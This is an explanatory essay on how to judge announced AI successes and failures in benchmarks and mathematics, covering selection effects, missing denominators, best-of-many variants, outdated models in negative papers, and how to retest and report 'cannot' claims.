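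First Proof's organisers also screened their problems. For the second batch, the contributors gave each candidate to several models for up to 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers finally used. Selecting problems partly because AI systems had failed to solve them made the test harder, while limiting the length of the known proof made it easier. A rate of 7 in 10 therefore applies to problems that passed both filters, and we can't generalise it to mathematics as a whole.

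The random conjectures have the highest rate of any Erdős or preprint record and the lowest cost, mainly because many of them were easy to refute as written. Jenne and colleagues found that roughly 60% of the counterexamples accepted from the first two passes were "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. One was a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who wrote these conjectures probably meant to exclude some such cases. A random sample is the right way to learn about a population, which here is whatever people have recently written down as a conjecture.

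Systems with very different abilities can also have similar success rates. The rate was 1% to 2% in the January database and 3% in September, but the January successes were mostly on easier problems, while Bloom had deliberately picked hard ones. The small difference is therefore compatible with a large improvement.

#### What counts as an attempt or a success

The FrontierMath Erdős test required proofs in Lean, so a model may find a correct argument and still fail because the argument is too hard to formalize. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an AI-generated disproof of another Erdős conjecture. The disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean library lacked a deep result that the prose version could cite.

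OpenAI's count is looser because it includes partial progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. The full solutions, about 234, would be 6% of the 4,000. But International Business Times reports that the manuscripts contain only results OpenAI considered significant enough to publish. If the model also solved problems that OpenAI left out, its real success rate was higher. The paper also mentions a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Readers can't tell why the two rates differ so much without both lists of problems and the criteria for success.

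The denominator of a success rate can also change when a system declines to answer. First Proof's third batch gave negative marks for wrong solutions, to encourage systems to decline when they had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five problems and got three right. It solved 30% of all the problems but 60% of those it answered. Which figure matters depends on whether someone wants problems solved or has to decide whether to trust an answer.

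The best score in that batch, nine problems right, also came from a combination of systems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five base models for ProofCouncil, the software that achieved it, including GPT-6 Astra. The extra two problems are evidence of what ProofCouncil can do with several models, at about 50 times the cost of GPT-6 Astra alone.

#### More attempts, and later results

Small tests leave a wide margin of error even before we consider these differences. If we treat the problems as a random sample, 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%, and 2 out of 68 with a rate from about 0.4% to 10%. GPT-6 Astra's result is not clearly better than those of the other four models. If GPT-6 Astra and one of the others were equally good and produced two solutions between them, both would come from GPT-6 Astra about a quarter of the time.

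Epoch AI, which ran the test, then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or different software. These are informative because Epoch AI reported the failures too:

| Conjecture | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
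| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 were each solved more than once, so the two benchmark successes were not flukes. Most of the other 63 conjectures had two to five attempts each, and none of the 172 attempts succeeded.

Suppose Epoch AI had announced only the cheapest solution to each of the five problems. It could have truthfully said that a model had solved five important open problems for less than $1,600. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, which is the figure someone would need to estimate what the next solution will cost.

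Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release. That is well above the 3% from September, but it can't be treated as a new score because outsiders don't know how many attempts or how much money the solutions took. The solutions do show that the September result was a limit for five models at $300 per problem, and that other systems or larger budgets could solve more of the conjectures.

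### What a success proves without a denominator

A missing denominator undermines claims about how often a system succeeds. It does not undermine the claim that the system can succeed. Suppose a company tries $n$ problems, independently and with success rate $p$, and announces any success it gets. The probability that it has something to announce is

$$P(\text{announcement})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If the company names one problem in advance and tries it once, a system that succeeds half the time is 50 times as likely to produce an announcement as one that succeeds 1% of the time. If the company tries 500 problems without disclosing the failures, the chances of having at least one success to announce are practically 100% and 99.3%, so an announcement is almost no evidence about which of these systems the company has. A genuine success still rules out $p=0$, however many attempts the company made.

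The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked and confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines. The proof would be just as correct if Claude had failed a thousand times before, on this problem or on others.

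This success refutes the claim that such systems only repeat what they have read, since no proof existed to repeat. It does not show how likely Claude is to solve the next famous problem, or what Claude can do alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

#### When the check can be wrong

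The number of attempts can still matter, because the argument assumes that the success is genuine. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly accepts 2% of wrong proofs. If a system produces 100 wrong proofs, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.98^{100}\approx0.87$. Someone who sees only the accepted proof therefore has good reason to ask how many others the system produced.

A proof checker such as Lean makes this problem very small, because it almost never accepts an invalid proof. But it can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, so someone still has to read the statement, which is sometimes easy. OpenAI's October release included a weaker result about the Riemann hypothesis, since superseded by the full proof, and Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement was only nine lines long and used a standard definition. A mismatch is a more realistic worry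 for problems with long or unusual definitions.

### Selecting the best of many variants

Test scores are noisy, so the best of many scores exaggerates a model's ability even when every score was measured fairly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A few companies had been able to test many variants of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To show how noisy the ratings were, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

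If $n$ variants are equally good, with true level $\mu$ and independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score among them is on average

$$E[\text{best score}]=\mu+c_n\sigma$$

where $c_n$ is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for 100. Suppose that each of ten variants would get 80% of all possible questions right, and each takes its own random sample of 500. The standard error is then 1.8 percentage points, so the best of the ten will score nearly 83% on average. A company that publishes this score appears to have gained three points, although it has only run the same quality of model ten times.

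Variants usually do differ, in which case selection also finds a better one. If their true levels are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, the part of the winner's lead over the average that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

When the real differences are as large as the noise, half of the winner's lead is real. To check, evaluators can test the winner again on new questions, or with new votes, and exclude the results used to select it from its score. Epoch AI followed a similar principle when it kept GPT-6 Astra's official score at 3%, although the model had solved 7% of the conjectures at least once in the wider set of attempts.

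If a computer has checked a proof, selecting it from among a hundred failures doesn't make it more likely to be wrong. The selection has to be reported only because it affects the cost, the success rate and how much credit the system deserves. OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, which describes the company's work on First Proof's first batch, discloses that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. The people who chose did part of the work, because recognising a correct proof of a research problem takes expertise.

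### Questions to ask of an announced success

The October release is a useful example to try these questions on, because OpenAI disclosed more about it than about its earlier results.

1. Is the claim that a system can do something, or that it does so often, cheaply or alone? A single confirmed solution from the release supports the first. Anyone who says that the model "solves open problems" in general needs the 4,000 as well.

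2. Who checked the result, and did they check the right statement? Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. They consider such repairs normal in research mathematics.

3. Was the solution new? An expert should search the literature for the result and for close relatives of the argument. In First Proof's second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues found that some correct solutions followed a published paper almost line by line without citing it.

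4. How many problems did the system try, how many times, and who chose them? A list published before the tests is best. "About 4,000" is much better than nothing, but readers also need to know which problems were on the list and how OpenAI decided that a result was significant enough to publish.

5. What did people contribute? Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions included the work on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people had edited. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, so readers can't check how much guidance the others contained.

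6. What did the whole effort cost, including the failures? OpenAI gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. As Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes, it did not give figures for individual problems, and an average over the results leaves out the cost of the roughly 3,600 problems for which OpenAI published nothing.

7. Can anyone outside repeat it? The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, whom Engadget quotes, advised people to treat the claim that a single prompt to a single agent was enough as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. His doubt concerns how the model found the proofs. A reader can accept a checked proof today and still wait for that evidence.

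## Judging and writing reports of failure

Critics select their evidence too. They publish the wrong answers that look most revealing, other writers repeat them, and few people check whether newer systems make the same mistakes. This leads to underclaiming, which means stating or implying that systems are less capable than the evidence shows. Bowman (2021) named the problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* and pointed out that it persists partly because researchers deliberately repeat successful tests with each new generation of models but rarely repeat failed ones.

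### Old results and hand-picked questions

In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could fool reading-comprehension systems, though not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original passages and 39 on the altered ones. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet, scored 89 and 69, with about half the errors on altered passages. But Bowman found prominent papers from 2020 that still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

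New research can also be out of date. Bowman randomly sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a major 2021 conference. None of them tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa got 96% right. Researchers could have run most of their BERT experiments on DeBERTa without changing their methods. A reader of this literature would have compared the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of much older ones.

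Another kind of underclaiming comes from adversarially collected tests, which consist of questions that a particular model got wrong. Suppose a strong model answers 99% of a million questions correctly, and a tester builds a new test from its 10,000 errors. The strong model scores 0% on this test. A much weaker model that gets 60% of the million right, with unrelated errors, scores about 60% and looks better. Even careful people sometimes disagree with the accepted answer, so a tester could collect only those questions and people would score zero too. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman recommends using such errors to identify the kinds of questions that give models trouble, and then collecting a representative sample of those kinds.

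Bowman presented underclaiming mainly as an overreaction to hype. But when readers of an early draft replied that ordinary academic incentives explain many of the examples better, Bowman largely agreed. Someone who proposes a new method has a reason to make existing systems look bad, and the author of a broad survey may simply copy an old description. Several of the papers that Bowman criticises cited an old failure and then presented their own solution to it, which fits the incentives explanation better than a reaction against hype. A weak comparison can make a new model's advantage look much larger. Delphi's developers reported accuracy of over 90% for their 2021 model, which was trained to make moral judgements, against 52% for GPT-3 without examples in the prompt. With some examples, GPT-3 reached about 84%.

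If incentives are the main cause, asking critics to be fairer will not help much. Reviewers would do better to ask whether the failed system was the strongest one available and whether the tester tried hard to get good results from it.

Some critics may also hope that stressing a system's weaknesses will discourage companies from using it harmfully. Bowman expects this to backfire. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias.

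### How far behind the published tests are

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the delay across a much larger literature. They searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and used an AI model to pick out 18,574 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index and GPT-5 scores 150.

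| Finding | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap behind the best model, with most test dates estimated | 10.45 points | 12,668 |
| Median gap where the paper states the test date | 3.52 points | 746 |
| Growth of the gap | 4.07 points a year | 12,242 |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about "AI" in general | 52.5% | 18,565 |
| Abstracts that state the reasoning setting | 2.2% | 1,044 |
| Full texts that state the reasoning setting | 21.2% | 524 |

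The last two rows cover only papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning.

The median gap of 10.45 points is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, but it depends on an assumption about test dates, which only 18% of the full texts gave. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap rose to 14.84 if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a year. The 3.52 figure doesn't depend on this assumption, but authors who report their test dates may also choose newer models, and papers that give test dates are much more common in medicine than in coding. The typical paper tested a weaker model than the best available, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

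The gap between the tested models and the best available ones is larger for readers than it was for the authors, because new models keep improving after the test. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. At that rate, a paper that tested the best model would be about 19 points behind for someone who read it 18 months later.

Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that papers with negative conclusions would test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but they found no such difference. After they adjusted for field, year and journal, the models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. This result is more informative than most non-significant results because the interval includes only trivial differences in the predicted direction. Errors in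 classifying the papers' conclusions could still have hidden a larger difference.

These data therefore do not show that critics pick weaker models than other researchers do. But the same delay distorts negative conclusions more than positive ones. The best systems of 2026 can usually do what a 2023 model could, but a 2023 model's failure is much weaker evidence of what they cannot do.

Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that the negative findings are wrong. They did not repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the failures would disappear with a better model.

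#### A score that falls from 80.8% to 9.9%

To illustrate how much the choice of model and settings might matter, Gringras and Salahshoor started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They multiplied it by nine fractions, one for each way of making the test less favourable, such as limiting reasoning or removing tools. The result was 9.9%. Small losses can compound quickly, since nine steps that each keep 90% of the score would leave only 39% of it.

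No model in their calculation actually went from 80.8% to 9.9%. Four of the fractions come from comparisons between different models:

| Supposed change | Share of the score kept | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | 90% | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4 |
| A cheaper model from the same family | 88% | Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Simpler software around the model | 53% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
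| No tools | 69% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o |

These four steps alone reduce the score to about 23%. Part of that loss comes from using older or weaker models, and nobody can tell how much. The "no tools" figure is the least convincing, because both models used the same software and neither lost its tools. The other five fractions are estimates based on related experiments. Multiplying all the fractions also assumes that the effects are independent, but a model that reasons for longer may need its tools less.

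Gringras and Salahshoor disclose these problems and present the figure only as an illustration. A tester could measure the effects properly by keeping one model fixed and changing one setting at a time, then several together. Until someone does this, the drop to 9.9% is not a reliable measure of the effect of poor elicitation.

### What became of three "cannot" claims

#### GPT-3 and common sense

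In August 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, with a subtitle saying that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". In one of their examples, someone with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

The article's examples came from 157 tests that Marcus and Davis published in full in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be difficult, tried them first on a game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped every question the game answered reasonably, without recording how many. Because they disclosed how they chose the questions, readers can see that the list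 shows that GPT-3 made these errors but not how often it made errors of this kind.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* that larger models would overcome such errors. In 2022 he gave six of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, which got four right and one wrong and gave one doubtful answer. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who retests only failures can't detect any decline. They reran 80 of the original examples, and GPT-3 succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. Some answers had become worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs on a log after two of six left and three others joined, but in the retest it counted five.

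Their objection is right, and chance makes the problem worse. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of six questions correctly. If it fails all six and someone asks them again, it will get at least four right about a third of the time without having improved. The increase from 45% to 50% could also easily be due to chance. Davis and Marcus did notice fewer bizarre answers in 2022, but their strict scoring did not capture this change.

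Alexander and Marcus disagreed less about the future than they seem to in their exchange. Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many new failures in physical and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same, as he explains in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He predicted that particular known errors would go away. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had never said such failures prove that purely statistical AI is a dead end.

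The particular errors mostly went away. A 2023 post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. So the failures were good evidence about GPT-3 but not about its successors. Marcus was also right that new models would make new mistakes, but almost everyone who disagreed with him expected that too.

#### Planning with blocks

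Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested whether language models can plan. Many of its test problems come from Blocks World, the block-stacking puzzle that the Apple team also used. In a second version, called Mystery Blocks World, the rules stay the same but the actions and relations have misleading names such as "attack" and "feast". GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and fewer than 5% of the renamed ones. Kambhampati and colleagues summed up their position in the title of a 2024 paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*.

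Later that year Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave the same problems to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* It solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. It recognised only 27% of the unsolvable problems as unsolvable.

The group treated o1-preview as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", so its performance did not refute the claim about ordinary language models. This is fair if the original claim was about models that write an answer directly. But anyone who took "LLMs can't plan" as a prediction about the next AI product would have been wrong within months.

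In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard planning tasks. Disguising the names in the tasks still lowered GPT-5's results, but by less than in earlier models. The general claim that these systems can't plan has failed, but the narrower finding that misleading names make planning harder for them still held for GPT-5. The group had built its test to measure this narrower effect, not the general claim, and because it reran the test itself, we know which part of its claim survived.

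#### The car wash

In February 2026 people shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Several well-known models recommended walking because the distance was so short, and their answers didn't account for the need to bring the car.

Some other models available that month answered correctly, so AI systems in general did not share this failure. A screenshot of one wrong answer usually leaves out the reasoning setting and the number of attempts. It shows that a model can miss an unstated requirement, but not how often it does so.

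### Telling an improvement from a patch

When a model suddenly solves a famous problem, its developer may have trained it on that problem. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (March 2022) raised this suspicion about GPT-3, which had once invented various absurd explanations for a meaningless correlation but now gave the same sensible answer every time.

That is weak evidence of a patch. Davis and Marcus found that the 2022 version's answers varied less in general. When they and Alexander separately asked it about a lawyer in a bathing suit, the first 15 words of the two answers were almost identical. General training to follow instructions could have made the model both more consistent and more sensible.

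A model can also learn the answer to a well-known problem without anyone intending it, if its training data includes discussions of the problem. Commenters on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* argued over whether this had happened. Marcus's and Alexander's posts mostly repeated GPT-3's wrong answers, which would not obviously help a later model. But the original list explained the right answers to some of the problems, such as tipping a wide table on its side to get it through a doorway.

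New problems can settle the matter better than guesses about the training data. To check for a patch of the car wash question, a tester could write many questions in which someone must bring an object along. One might ask whether to walk or drive to a garage across the street for a brake inspection. The tester should also write questions with similar wording where walking is right, such as buying a sponge at a nearby car wash. A model that has merely learned to say "drive" will get these wrong. The figures below are invented, but they show what to look for:

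| Questions answered correctly | Old model | New model with a patch | New model with a general improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The famous question, asked repeatedly | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| New questions where the car must come along | 15% | 20% | 85% |
| Similar questions where walking is right | 95% | 50% | 95% |

The tester can subtract the gain on the new questions from the gain on the famous one:

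$$\text{patched: }(95-10)-(20-15)=80\qquad\text{improved: }(95-10)-(85-15)=15$$

A large difference means that most of the gain is specific to the famous question, whether a patch or leaked answers caused it. A small difference doesn't rule out some special training, but such training can't explain the gain on questions that nobody had published. The tester should keep the new questions private until the tests are finished, and should not choose them because the old model failed them. Choosing them that way would make the old model's score artificially low, and any new model would seem to have improved.

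### Writing a negative result

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the tester set out to trick it or a model like it.

Gringras and Salahshoor's checklist, VERSIO-AI, goes further. It has 13 items in four groups:

| Group | What the author reports |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, how the tester accessed it, and when |
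| Choice and comparison | Why the tester chose this model from its family, whether the claim concerns the best models or only this one, and how people or other systems did |
| Configuration | Reasoning setting and budget, tools, surrounding software, and prompts |
| Analysis | Sampling settings, number of runs per question, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the kind of models the claim covers or, where relevant, the reasoning setting. Stating all three would take about two sentences. This minimum omits the test date, which seems a mistake because missing dates were the main source of uncertainty in their own study. A separate specification for the checklist does require the date, and they say they have not yet reconciled the two versions.

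A checklist makes a test easier to interpret, but an author can fill in every item after using a poor prompt, or after trying ten kinds of puzzle and reporting only the one with the worst results. Registering the prediction in advance helps with selective reporting. Before testing, the author deposits a dated plan that names the tasks, the expected failure rate, the number of attempts and the result that would prove the claim wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did this for their own study, so readers know that they expected negative papers to use weaker models and were wrong. They also list where they departed from the plan. For instance, they had promised to pause if two human coders disagreed too often about which model a paper mainly tested, but they did not pause when this happened.

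A report of failures should include every question, answer and score, including the successes, so that others can look for faulty items, compare results in pairs and rerun the same questions later. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis described his examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentioned leaving out about ten correct answers to variations on one story. Disclosing this was useful, but publishing the omitted answers would have been more useful.

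Opponents can also design a test together. Alexander and Marcus could not bet on whether GPT-4 would make mistakes, because both expected it to. They would have needed a question on which their predictions differed, such as the share of 200 new common-sense problems that GPT-4 would solve. Each side could write half the problems without trying them on any model first, and both could agree on the scoring and prompts.

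Finally, a negative result should include a date for retesting. Song and colleagues call for lasting collections of known failures that researchers would update and run on the latest models. These collections should also include similar problems that older models solved, since Davis and Marcus found that answers can get worse. Six months is a reasonable interval because the best models have recently been gaining about six index points in that time. Until someone repeats the test, writers who cite the result should name the model and the date in the same sentence.

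#### Rewriting a headline

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "When Reasoning Models Can't Compute an Addition". The researchers replaced the digits and signs in simple sums with other symbols and gave the models a table for translating them back. In the easiest condition, the symbols were meaningless strings of letters. In the hardest, they were words that formed a question, such as "what is the capital of France", which could lead a model to answer "Paris" instead of adding.

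Each condition used five sums, which every model attempted ten times. The results for the two reasoning models were very different:

| Correct sums | Meaningless strings | Words forming a question with a one-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 40% |

In the hardest condition, o1 failed three times out of 50, which is not significantly worse than its perfect score in the other conditions. De Leeuw and colleagues nevertheless concluded that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities. Their results don't support this conclusion, and o1's results are evidence against their paper's subtitle.

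The DeepSeek-R1 figures also need checking. Its scores are identical to those of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, in four of the five conditions. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, and the individual answers would show which. If the figures are correct, a supportable headline would be "Misleading words sharply reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on coded sums but had little effect on o1". The abstract could then say:

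> We gave each model five coded sums, ten times each, at default settings. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 96% of trials when the symbols were meaningless and in 40% when they formed a question with a one-word answer. OpenAI's o1 (17 December 2024 version) was right in 100% and 94%, respectively. We chose the wording to mislead the models, and we have not tested newer models.
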